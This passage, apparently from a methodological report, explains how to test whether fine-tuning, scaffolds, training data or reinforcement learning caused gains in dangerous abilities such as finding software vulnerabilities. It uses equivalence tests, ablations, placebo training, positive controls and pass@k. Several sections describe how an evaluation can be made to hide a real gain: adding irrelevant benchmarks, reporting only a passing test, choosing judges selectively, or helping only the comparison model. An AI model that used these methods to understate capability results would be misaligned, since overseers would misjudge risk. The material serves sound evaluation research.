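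The table applies these corrections to the running example, keeping the observed difference at 2 points. The third row assumes a standard error of 1.5 points, in line with Wang's figures. The fourth assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a project, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.

| How the developer runs the 200 questions | Standard error | Upper bound | Questions needed for 80% power |
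|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each model | 5.0 points | 10.2 points | 1,240 per model |
| Same questions, one answer each | 3.5 points | 7.8 points | 620 |
| Same questions, many answers each | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | 110 |
| Same questions, one answer each, ten per project | 4.9 points | 10.0 points | 1,170 |

Only the third design excludes a 5-point gain, and the developer would have to apply the correction for projects to that design too.

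Many tests also use a language model as a judge, for instance to decide whether a reported bug is real. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53–70% too small in two applications. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the error from these choices. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, attributes only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons between models to the judge. But Messing measured disagreement between judges, whereas Kaplan scored the same replies twice with one judge. A judge that is too strict with both models does little harm to a comparison between them, but one that can't recognise the kind of bug the fine-tuned model has learned to find would hide the effect completely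 and consistently.

### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning also involves chance. The training seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between data sets and recipes. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than any of those differences.

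The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. If the developer's runs varied as much, and it trained one model on code reviews and one on other text, the seeds alone would give the difference a standard error of 6.2 points. An observed difference of 2 points would then have an upper bound of about 12, however many questions the developer asked. To exclude a 5-point gain with 80% power it would need

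2 × (2.49 × 4.4/5)² ≈ 10

training runs of each kind. Even this is a rough guide, because three runs are too few to measure variation well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. Other training is more stable. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tuning run with a new seed, the measured effects were 12.1 and 12.4 points.

The developer does not need repeated runs if its claim concerns only one finished release, which it can compare directly with the same checkpoint without further training. If it plans to use the code reviews again, it needs repeated runs because the result of a single run could be due to luck.

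### Abilities that rarely appear

When a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, the model may never succeed. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so the developer can't rule out a success rate of 3%. After n attempts with no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

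A fine-tuned model that failed to break into a protected system 100 times might still have a 3% success rate, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then expect about 30 successes. The fine-tuning could have added at most 3 percentage points, since the comparison model's success rate can't be below 0%. Lowering this upper limit on the success rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. The attempts must also be independent and varied, because 3,000 attempts on one system reveal little about how the model would do on others.

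A margin in percentage points can mislead at such low rates. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is well within a margin of 5 points, but it gives an attacker twenty times as many successes. A limit on the ratio between the two rates makes more sense here, though testing it requires many replies. Kaplan calculates that merely distinguishing a 0.4% rate from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

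### Tests that cannot register a gain

An equivalence test can succeed because the questions are too easy or too hard to reveal a gain. If both models solve 98% of 200 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an upper bound of 2.3. This appears to exclude a 5-point gain, but the score could have risen by at most 2 points. A test that both models almost always fail has the same defect. Wang notes that failure on very hard problems is expected anyway, so it provides hardly any information.

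Kaplan's study shows how a result can depend on a test's settings, although it measured a model's tendencies and not its capabilities. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model now sought more resources or influence than its tasks required. When the model reasoned before answering, its score was within 3 points of that of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points worse. Reasoning brought every version close to a perfect score, and this ceiling explains part of the 30-point difference but can't explain most of it. The narrow interval found with reasoning on was correct for that setting, but it didn't accurately describe what the training had done. A developer's interval is likewise valid only for the scaffold and settings of its test, and weak elicitation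 can hide a gain just as a ceiling can.

A gain can also be hard to see in an average score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that the overall score for seven tendencies did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted. If the code reviews raised the model's score on memory errors by 20 points, and memory errors made up 5% of a general coding test, the total score would rise by one point.

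The best way for a developer to show that its test could have detected an effect is to include a positive control, a known cause of such an effect. For example, it could fine-tune another copy of the checkpoint on enough worked examples of vulnerabilities to add about 5 points on an earlier test, then check that the new test detects the gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested ways of making models cheaper to run, including two that had lowered quality in earlier work, and detected the effect of both. It also included a method mathematically proven to leave the model's output unchanged apart from rounding. Any difference there would have meant a fault in the experiment, and this check revealed two faults during development.

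### Many benchmarks to choose from

Researchers who run many tests usually require stronger evidence from each, because some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a ranking of nine models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

That caution is appropriate when someone claims to have found an effect, but it also makes it easier to deny one. With 20 benchmarks, a common correction raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to about 3. A real 5-point gain with a standard error of 2 points would be significant on its own but not after the correction. A developer could therefore make an effect look absent by adding irrelevant benchmarks.

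The developer could also run equivalence tests on ten benchmarks and report whichever one passed. If the fine-tuning added 5 points on every benchmark, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one test would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Requiring all ten to pass removes this problem without a correction for multiple tests, but each test then needs much more than 80% power. The developer could choose prompts and judges selectively in the same way. Messing cites a finding by Baumann and colleagues that someone choosing models and prompts to suit a conclusion could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects. The developer should therefore record its benchmarks, prompts, judge and margin before it sees any scores.

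### Choosing a margin for a dangerous ability

The margin is a judgement about how large an effect must be to matter, and it can't be derived from statistics. Doctors can sometimes set it by asking patients what change they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Another method takes the margin from an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, an attempt to replicate an experiment on brain stimulation, set the margin at the effect size that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. This method is reasonable for showing that the original evidence was weak, but it would be a poor way to set a safety margin, because a small and careless earlier study would justify a large margin.

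For a dangerous ability, the margin should depend on what the developer will do once it has judged the step's effect to be negligible. For example, it may plan to train a stronger model on the same code reviews, expect that model to score 55% without them, and have promised extra safeguards at 60%. An effect of 5 points would bring that model to 60%, so the margin has to be smaller than 5 points, and smaller still if the 55% forecast is uncertain or the reviews might help a stronger model more. A benchmark score is also only a proxy for harm, so five more points on simple flaws that existing tools already find may matter less than one more point on flaws that would let an attacker take over a computer.

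Margins also add up. If a developer tests three steps, each with a margin of 5 points, and all three pass, the combined gain could still be almost 15 points. To show that the total gain is below 5 points, the developer has to divide the 5 points among the steps, and smaller margins require many more questions.

### What Bayes factors add

Excluding a 5-point gain supports the claim that the effect is small, but no number of questions can show that it is zero. A likelihood ratio instead compares how well two exact hypotheses predict the data. If the model scores 50% without fine-tuning and 52% with it on 200 separate questions, that result is only 1.1 times as likely if fine-tuning added nothing as if it added 5 points. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong.

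A Bayes factor replaces the single figure of 5 points with a range of effects that seemed plausible before the test, and averages over the range. Halsey gives 3 as a common threshold for moderate evidence of no effect and 10 for strong evidence. The choice of range can matter as much as the data. Suppose that the developer asks 1,240 questions per model and finds no difference at all:

| Effects considered equally plausible if the fine-tuning helped | Bayes factor for no effect |
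|---|---|
| 0 to 5 points | 2 |
| 0 to 12 points | 5 |
| 0 to 50 points | 20 |

A developer could obtain "strong evidence" of no effect by comparing an effect of zero with gains of up to 50 points that nobody expected. The upper confidence bound from the same data is 3.3 points in all three cases, so it is safer to use when ruling out a step as the cause of a gain.

One advantage of Bayes factors is that a developer can combine them with what it already knew. Multiplying the odds before the test by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. If the odds were 100 to 1 that fine-tuning on radiological images had left a model's limericks unaffected, a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of no effect raises them to 200 to 1. Code reviews teach programmers to notice faulty code, so a developer has much less reason to assume in advance that fine-tuning on them left a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities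 unchanged. If the odds of no effect were even, the same Bayes factor would leave a one-in-three chance that the fine-tuning had helped.

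## Retraining or rerunning without the intervention

The most direct evidence about an intervention comes from an ablation, in which the developer builds and tests a comparison model the same way but without the intervention. If the two models differ in anything else, testing them on more questions doesn't help. The cost of an ablation depends mostly on how early in development the intervention came, and even the most expensive version leaves some differences uncontrolled.

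### From switching off a scaffold to retraining from scratch

Switching off a scaffold is the easiest option because the model's weights stay the same. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and tested the weaker model on 3,900 questions about what people in a described scene believe or want. Its average accuracy was 49% without a scaffold and 91% with the best one. Training can't explain this difference, because the model wasn't retrained. But a scaffold usually has several parts. Most of the gain here came from moving work into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and forcing answers into the right format, and switching off the whole scaffold can't show which of these mattered.

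Switching off a scaffold also removes only its effect during the test. If the developer trained the model on transcripts that an earlier model produced with the same scaffold, some of the scaffold's influence remains in the weights.

To test the effect of a fine-tuning step, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before it and train a second copy differently. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, ran a very strict version of this comparison. Two copies of a model started from identical weights and received the same rewards during training, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair Schulz trained. An ordinary evaluation before the new task may not reveal any difference between the copies, so a developer that tests its two models right after fine-tuning could find no effect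 and still see one after the next round of training.

Branching from a checkpoint gets harder when other training came after the step being tested. Suppose the developer fine-tuned the model on code reviews and then rewarded it for completing programming tasks. The developer has to repeat the second stage on the comparison copy for the same length of time. If both copies are instead trained until they reach a target score, their scores will match, and the code reviews will seem to have had no effect even if they halved the training needed. Branching also can't remove the effects of training before the checkpoint. If the pre-training data already contained many code reviews, the comparison measures only the effect of adding more.

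To test the effect of pre-training data, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. One training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and a $476,000 contract covered all their pre-training runs. These models are small by the standards of leading developers, which could hardly afford to retrain their largest models for every causal claim.

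A developer who retrains from scratch must also decide what should replace the missing data. To keep the amount of training equal, O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which meant a little repetition of the remaining documents for the models with less data. Random differences between runs also remain uncontrolled unless the developer can pay for several runs of each kind.

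A developer that can't afford any of this can retrain small models and extrapolate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text. An unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computation to predict medical text as badly as the largest filtered models, and this factor grew with model size. Someone who had retrained only the smallest models would have greatly underestimated what the medical text contributed to the largest ones. Training at several sizes reveals such a trend, but the developer still has to assume that the trend continues up to the size of the model in question.

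### Placebo training

Suppose the copy fine-tuned on code reviews scores 52%, while the checkpoint it started from scores 45%. The seven-point gain may come from what the reviews teach about faulty code, or from something any fine-tuning would do, such as getting the model used to short answers.

Placebo training separates these explanations. The developer trains a third copy for the same number of steps and with the same settings, but on text unrelated to vulnerabilities. If this copy also scores 52%, fine-tuning caused the seven-point gain, but the content of the code reviews did not.

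A placebo can closely match the real training. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), the control models trained on the same prompts in the same order, with the same possible answers and number of updates. Only the answer attached to each prompt differed. The simplest control shuffled a teacher model's answers among the prompts, which removed only the connection between each prompt and the teacher's choice.

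İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content*, used a similar placebo to test whether small coding models can learn from records of their own errors. One version was trained on the real records, and the placebo version on records that paired errors with the wrong tasks. Each version had four attempts at every task. The version trained on real records solved 8 tasks, the untrained model also solved 8, and the placebo version solved 10. İşcan says this is not evidence of equivalence, and the numbers are too small for any firm conclusion. Still, if the version trained on real records had solved 10 tasks, a comparison with the untrained model alone would have made the training look useful, even though the placebo version solved just as many.

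A placebo that also improves the model can hide the effect of the real training. General programming text would be a bad placebo for the code reviews, because it may also teach a model to notice flaws. Training on wrong answers, by contrast, might make a model worse, which would make the real training look better than it is. A developer that wants to show its fine-tuning did not cause the gain should worry more about a placebo that helps.

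### Why a null result needs a positive control

Many mistakes in retraining make the two models score about the same, as they would if the intervention were harmless. For example, the developer may have loaded the wrong checkpoint, set the learning rate so low that the model learned nothing, or forgotten to attach the newly trained weights before the test.

A rough calculation shows how much this possibility weakens a null result. Suppose a working experiment would detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A null result is then 95/20, or almost 5, times as likely if the effect is absent as if it is present. Now suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that a fault has made the two models effectively identical. If the effect is real, the chance of a null result rises from 20% to

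0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 20% ≈ 39%

and the ratio falls to about 2.5. Half the strength of the evidence has gone.

A positive control, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned on worked examples of vulnerabilities, restores most of the confidence that the comparison would have detected an effect, if the copy goes through the same training code and test. The control's known effect should be about as large as the one the developer wants to rule out. Training a model on the test's answers would raise its score enormously, but would show only that the training code works at all.

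Rathi and Radford found that their smallest models, even when trained on all the medical text, were too weak at the exam questions to show whether filtering made a difference. They instead measured how well these models predicted medical text, and used the exam questions only for the largest models.

### An effect that appears only in combination

Fine-tuning that does nothing with one scaffold can still matter with another, as in the invented case of the notes beside suspicious lines. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025), in *Humains-Junior*, provide a real example. They started from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and made two changes. The scaffold was a prompt that told the model to check its claims against a supplied document before answering. The fine-tuning used customer-service conversations in which larger models had worked with this scaffold. They then tested all four combinations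 on 500 questions:

| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fine-tuning | 55.0% | 58.5% | +3.5 points |
| With the fine-tuning | 55.0% | 72.7% | +17.7 points |
| Effect of the fine-tuning | 0.0 points | +14.2 points | |

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other:

(72.7 − 58.5) − (55.0 − 55.0) = 14.2 points

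A developer that tested the fine-tuning alone would have found no difference. An equivalence test with a margin of 6 points could also have led it to conclude that the effect was negligible. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions, the upper confidence bound would be about 5.2 points, and using the same questions for both would probably lower it. The developer would then have added the scaffold and released a model to which the fine-tuning contributed 14.2 points. Asking more questions would only have narrowed the confidence interval around zero.

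The example also shows why a gain can't always be divided into shares. Removing the fine-tuning from the finished system loses 14.2 of the 17.7 points, or 80%, and removing the scaffold instead loses all of them. The shares add up to 180% because the same 14.2 points depend on both changes. So neither change is a minor cause, if that means most of the gain would have occurred without it.

All three authors worked for Inpris, the company that built the model, and the training conversations came from the company's own products. The paper's main claim is that the small model matches GPT-4o, which was also one of the three judges. The paper gives GPT-4o's score on the first 100 questions as 78% in one place and 73.5% in another. These problems affect the reliability of that claim more than that of the table, where GPT-4o was only a judge and the same judges scored every version.

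The table rests on a single fine-tuned model with no placebo training for comparison, so any practice with structured answers might have worked just as well. The scaffold also makes the model write out an analysis before its response, which may appeal to the judges. Chance in the choice of questions is a less likely explanation, because treating the four results as separate samples gives the interaction a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 23 points. The 14.2-point estimate is provisional until others repeat the comparison, which they can do because the company has released the model. The warning about testing one change alone doesn't depend on the exact figure.

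### When either change would have been enough

The opposite problem arises when either of two changes can produce the gain alone. Suppose the developer trained its model on code reviews and bug reports, and either set is enough to teach it how programs fail on unexpected input. The model scores 40% with neither set and 52% with one or both. Removing only the code reviews leaves the score at 52%, and so does removing only the bug reports. A developer that removes one set at a time will conclude that neither caused the 12-point gain, and will have no explanation for it.

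The table compares this case with two others that give the same scores at the start and the end.

| How the two sets of data work | Neither | Reviews only | Reports only | Both | Adding reviews to neither | Removing reviews from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half the gain | 40% | 46% | 46% | 52% | +6 | −6 |
| The gain needs both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 52% | 0 | −12 |
| Either is enough | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% | +12 | 0 |

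Adding a change by itself can't reveal an effect that depends on another change, as in *Humains-Junior*. Removing a change from the finished model misses its effect if another change can produce the same gain. When there are only two changes, running both experiments detects both kinds of effect.

Removing one change and looking for a difference is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the result would not have occurred without it. In the standard counterexample, two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, so neither counts as a cause. Legal theorists have proposed instead the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The code reviews pass this test because, together with the base model and the scaffold, they are enough for a score of 52% without the bug reports,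 and the score falls to 40% when the developer removes them from that set.

The developer has to remove changes in sets. It takes out the reviews and the reports together, sees the score fall, and then puts each back alone. The number of combinations doubles with every additional change, from 8 for three changes to 1,024 for ten. Testing each of ten changes alone and removing each from the finished model requires only 22 models, including one with all the changes and one with none. But this shortcut fails if, for example, the gain can come either from A and B together or from C and D together, because no single change produces the gain and removing any one change leaves it intact.

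Grouping the changes by content and removing everything related to software security at once takes fewer runs than removing each change separately. If the gain remains, the model didn't need any of that material to achieve it, provided none of the material was lowering the score. The same material might still produce the gain in another model.

The right test therefore depends on the developer's plans. If it wants to make the next release safer by withdrawing the code reviews, the but-for test correctly shows that withdrawing them alone will achieve nothing. If it wants to train a different model on the reviews, it needs to know what effect they can have without the bug reports.

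Two small, separate effects can look like two factors that compensate for each other. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small models on simple stories and measured how well their internal activity predicted recordings of people's brains. Shuffling the word order lowered the score by 0.004, and swapping words with others of the same part of speech lowered it by 0.007. With three models for each version, neither drop was distinguishable from chance. Models trained with both alterations had the lowest score, 0.096, against 0.107 for intact text. Word order and word choice might compensate for each other, but two separate effects, each too small to detect, explain the result equally well, because the individual drops add up to the full difference of 0.011.

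### Ruling out a rival explanation

Ablations can also test explanations of an undisputed change. O'Brien and colleagues removed pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a long list of specialised biology terms. The strictest version of this filter removed about 8% of the documents. If they had instead removed one virology paper at a time, the model would probably not have changed, because other papers state the same facts, and each paper would have wrongly seemed harmless.

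They tested the models on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. On multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the four filtered versions scored between 34.0% and 36.8%. On questions where the model never saw the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones between 24.4% and 26.8%. The unfiltered model served as a positive control, since its scores show that both tests could detect the knowledge. The removed text accounts for practically all of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the second test, but only a third to a half of it on the first.

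The filter might instead have lowered the scores by removing quiz-like documents, leaving the models unpractised at multiple choice. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened for biology. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them went from 9.7 to 9.8 points. If lack of practice had caused the gap, the fine-tuning should have narrowed it, so this explanation can be ruled out.

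They also reported no damage to unrelated abilities, though the evidence for this is weaker. The average on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model and between 55.5% and 57.9% for the filtered ones, which rules out a large general loss. But each version was trained only once, and the filtered versions ranged from 47% to 54% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, so a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

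One way to rule out an explanation is to supply the thing that is supposedly missing, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Another is to find a case where the supposed cause occurs without the effect. In 2026, researchers used the second approach to investigate why fine-tuning a model on a different model's answers often makes it worse at mathematics. They trained several "student" models on a "teacher" model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores for following instructions and for multiple choice, but some did much worse on problems that need long reasoning.

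Imitating a weak teacher can't fully explain why the students got worse, because models from the Qwen family also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A weak teacher may still add to the damage.

The researchers also considered whether the damage came from text to which the student assigned a low probability, since such text might push the weights in erratic directions. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher were even less probable than its chat answers, yet did less harm, so low probability alone is not enough to cause the damage. Improbable prose may still do some harm, because the lists also differ from prose in containing no reasoning for a student to copy.

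A third explanation was that the training had only added noise to the weights. The researchers taught students to switch between two labelled modes, their own and the teacher's, and performance fell only in the teacher's mode. Noise would have lowered it in both. This result convincingly rules out noise for training that adds a small set of weights to the model. When the researchers changed all the weights instead, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got worse in both modes, so noise remains a possible explanation for that model.

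They concluded that the training forces students into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they handle badly. Ruling out three other explanations doesn't establish this one, because there may be more. The better evidence is that a little training on a student's own earlier answers, which contained nothing related to the benchmarks, usually restored most of its ability. As a control, they also trained students on their own answers rewritten in pirate talk. Those students lost little except on the test of following instructions, so unusual text alone did not cause the loss of ability.

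In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) tried to rule out an explanation by checking whether the effect appeared without its supposed cause. They fine-tuned seven models on reading questions in Arabic and tested them in three related languages, Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese. They used Japanese, Korean and French as negative controls, because a benefit from being related to Arabic should not appear in those languages. Each language had 100 questions.

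After an adjustment for starting score, the languages related to Arabic gained 8.2 points less than the others. Their unadjusted average gain was larger, at 10.9 points compared with 6.5, but they started at 59.9% and the others at 82.7%, so they had much more room to improve. The most telling single result, which doesn't depend on the adjustment, is that GPT-OSS-120B improved by 33 points in French and 32 in Korean, neither of which is related to Arabic.

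This is enough to show that relatedness was not the main source of the gains, but not that it contributed nothing. Two of the seven models accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the adjustment treats 42 results from those seven models as independent. The related languages gained more in four models and less in three, as a share of the room for improvement.

The experiment also lacked a control trained on an unrelated language, since every model was fine-tuned on Arabic. Fine-tuning another copy on the same questions in Korean would have been a more direct test. If Hebrew scores had then improved just as much, Hebrew's relationship to Arabic would not have explained the gain. Haj Ahmed and colleagues instead let the models reason before answering, without fine-tuning them. GPT-OSS-120B gained 41 points this way, more than the 33.5 it gained on average from the Arabic training. This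 suggests that it could already read these languages and that the training mainly helped it give answers in the form the test required.

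## Whether the capability was there before the intervention

A developer can accept that its fine-tuning raised a score from 42% to 52% and still claim that the fine-tuning only brought out an existing ability. Other denials need evidence that an effect is absent, but the developer can support this one by getting the comparison model to find the extra flaws that the fine-tuned model found, without the fine-tuning. This demonstration is convincing only if the developer tries just as hard with the fine-tuned model.

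### Equal help for both models

Elicitation is the effort a developer makes to get a model to show an ability it already has. It can take the form of a better prompt, a better scaffold, more attempts or a small amount of training. Suppose, as before, that a prompt explaining the required answer form lifts the comparison model to 52%. The same prompt might help the fine-tuned model too:

| | Original prompt | Better prompt |
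|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 42% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned model, if the ability was already there | 52% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned model, if the fine-tuning added to the ability | 52% | 60% |

If a developer gives the better prompt only to the comparison model, both models will score 52% whichever row is true, and the developer may miss 8 points of ability that the intervention added.

The comparison is fairer when the same effort goes into finding a good prompt for each model, even if the prompts end up different. A base model often needs a few worked examples before it answers in a usable form, while a fine-tuned model may do better without them. An evaluator could, for instance, try 50 prompts on each model, keep the best one for each and test it on fresh questions.

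Too much help can also make the earlier model seem more capable than it was. A prompt that names the faulty function gives away the answer, and training on thousands of worked vulnerabilities may teach the skill that the developer says was already there. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as training that makes a behaviour more frequent when the model could already produce it in practice with limited attempts and computation. Creation is training that extends the range of behaviour the model can produce within those limits. The definition needs these limits because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so without them every ability would count as already there. A developer who claims that a capability was already there should therefore report how many attempts, how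 much computation and which tools the earlier model needed.

### Counting attempts

Researchers often measure what a model can produce with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that finds a certain flaw on 1% of its attempts looks incapable on a single attempt, but its chance of finding the flaw at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. At a success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is only about 23%.

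Researchers usually estimate pass@k from more than k attempts at each problem. If 3 of 256 attempts succeed, a random 64 of the 256 would include at least one success 58% of the time, so the estimated pass@64 for that problem is 58%. Researchers then average these estimates over all the problems in the test.

Guessing inflates pass@k. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. A working exploit is much harder to find by luck. An attacker can also recognise one by running it, whereas someone with 256 attempted proofs may be unable to tell which one is right. Pass@k is therefore a better guide to danger for hacking than for tasks where the result is hard to check.

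### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The largest dispute over whether a capability was already there concerns reinforcement learning with automatic checking. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* suggests that explicit reinforcement learning may have produced Claude Mythos's hacking skill, so it matters whether such training can create an ability or only bring one out.

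In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts per problem.

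An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training made the model far more reliable on problem A but unable to solve problem B. Its average single-attempt score rose ninefold, although it can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

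Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models had reached correct answers by guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the original model had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. The programming results also suggest that the models weren't guessing, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The distilled model did better than the same model before distillation at every number of attempts. This result serves as a positive control for pass@k, because it shows that the measure can detect a gain.

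*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives the clearest example of a capability that was there before the intervention. It isolates 29 problems that a small model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The model from before the training solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, so its original failures were weak evidence that it lacked the ability. The study also found that longer training added a modest but real gain in reasoning.

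Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model's pass@256 can fall even if the model has learned something new. During training, a model usually makes about eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of around 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model no longer solves some other problems. These losses may hide gains on newly solvable problems in the overall score.

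Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in one batch of 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of being solved at least once in the next batch with no training in between. Sampling the original model a second time would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

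They also designed a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. Within 256 attempts, the model trained this way matched or beat the original on all four tests, but the gains were 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 10 points. The 10-point gain was on a contest with 30 problems, so it amounts to three more problems solved. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can do, but they are weaker support for the claim that it adds much.

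Stronger evidence of added ability comes from longer or more carefully staged training. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but reached a plateau on others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), staged training brought a model to a 100% success rate on a family of artificial problems built to require unfamiliar strategies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features inside a model that were linked to reasoning and emerged only during training, which also hints at added ability.

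But a model can succeed more often without learning a new method. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. The models taught only one method levelled off at success rates of about 60% and 50%. The model taught both did better by learning which to use on each problem.

Tool use complicates the comparison because more attempts can't always make up for too few steps in each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to look up the director and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help unless the model happens to know one of the answers. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.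 They gave a model 64 attempts, with up to five searches each, at 100 questions that needed linked searches like these. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that it had never solved before and failed one that it had. The counts were the same for another 100 questions that needed two unrelated searches.

These numbers are small. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had left out, the model gained three and lost three, so a few problems evidently move in each direction by chance. If gains and losses on the search questions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would turn up about 4% of the time. Zhai and colleagues have some evidence of added ability, but "substantial" is too strong a word for the expansion on linked questions. They report that the training worked by favouring strategies the model already had, and that it mainly improved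 how the model used what it found.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of training depends on what the starting model can do. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has the component skills but never combines them, learning may or may not begin. If it lacks a component, there is little for the training to reinforce.

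Qu tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two combined. Before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each. Two of the models still scored zero after the training, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average of 48%. According to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before the training began, and it improved because the training had these few successes to reward.

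For Gemma, six successes in 128,000 attempts would be about one in 21,000. Someone who can easily check answers automatically and has plenty of computing power might say Gemma already had the ability, but hardly anyone else would. Qu's results are also a reason not to conclude too quickly that an ability is missing, because some of the models failed almost every isolated test of the second operation yet used it correctly inside longer solutions.

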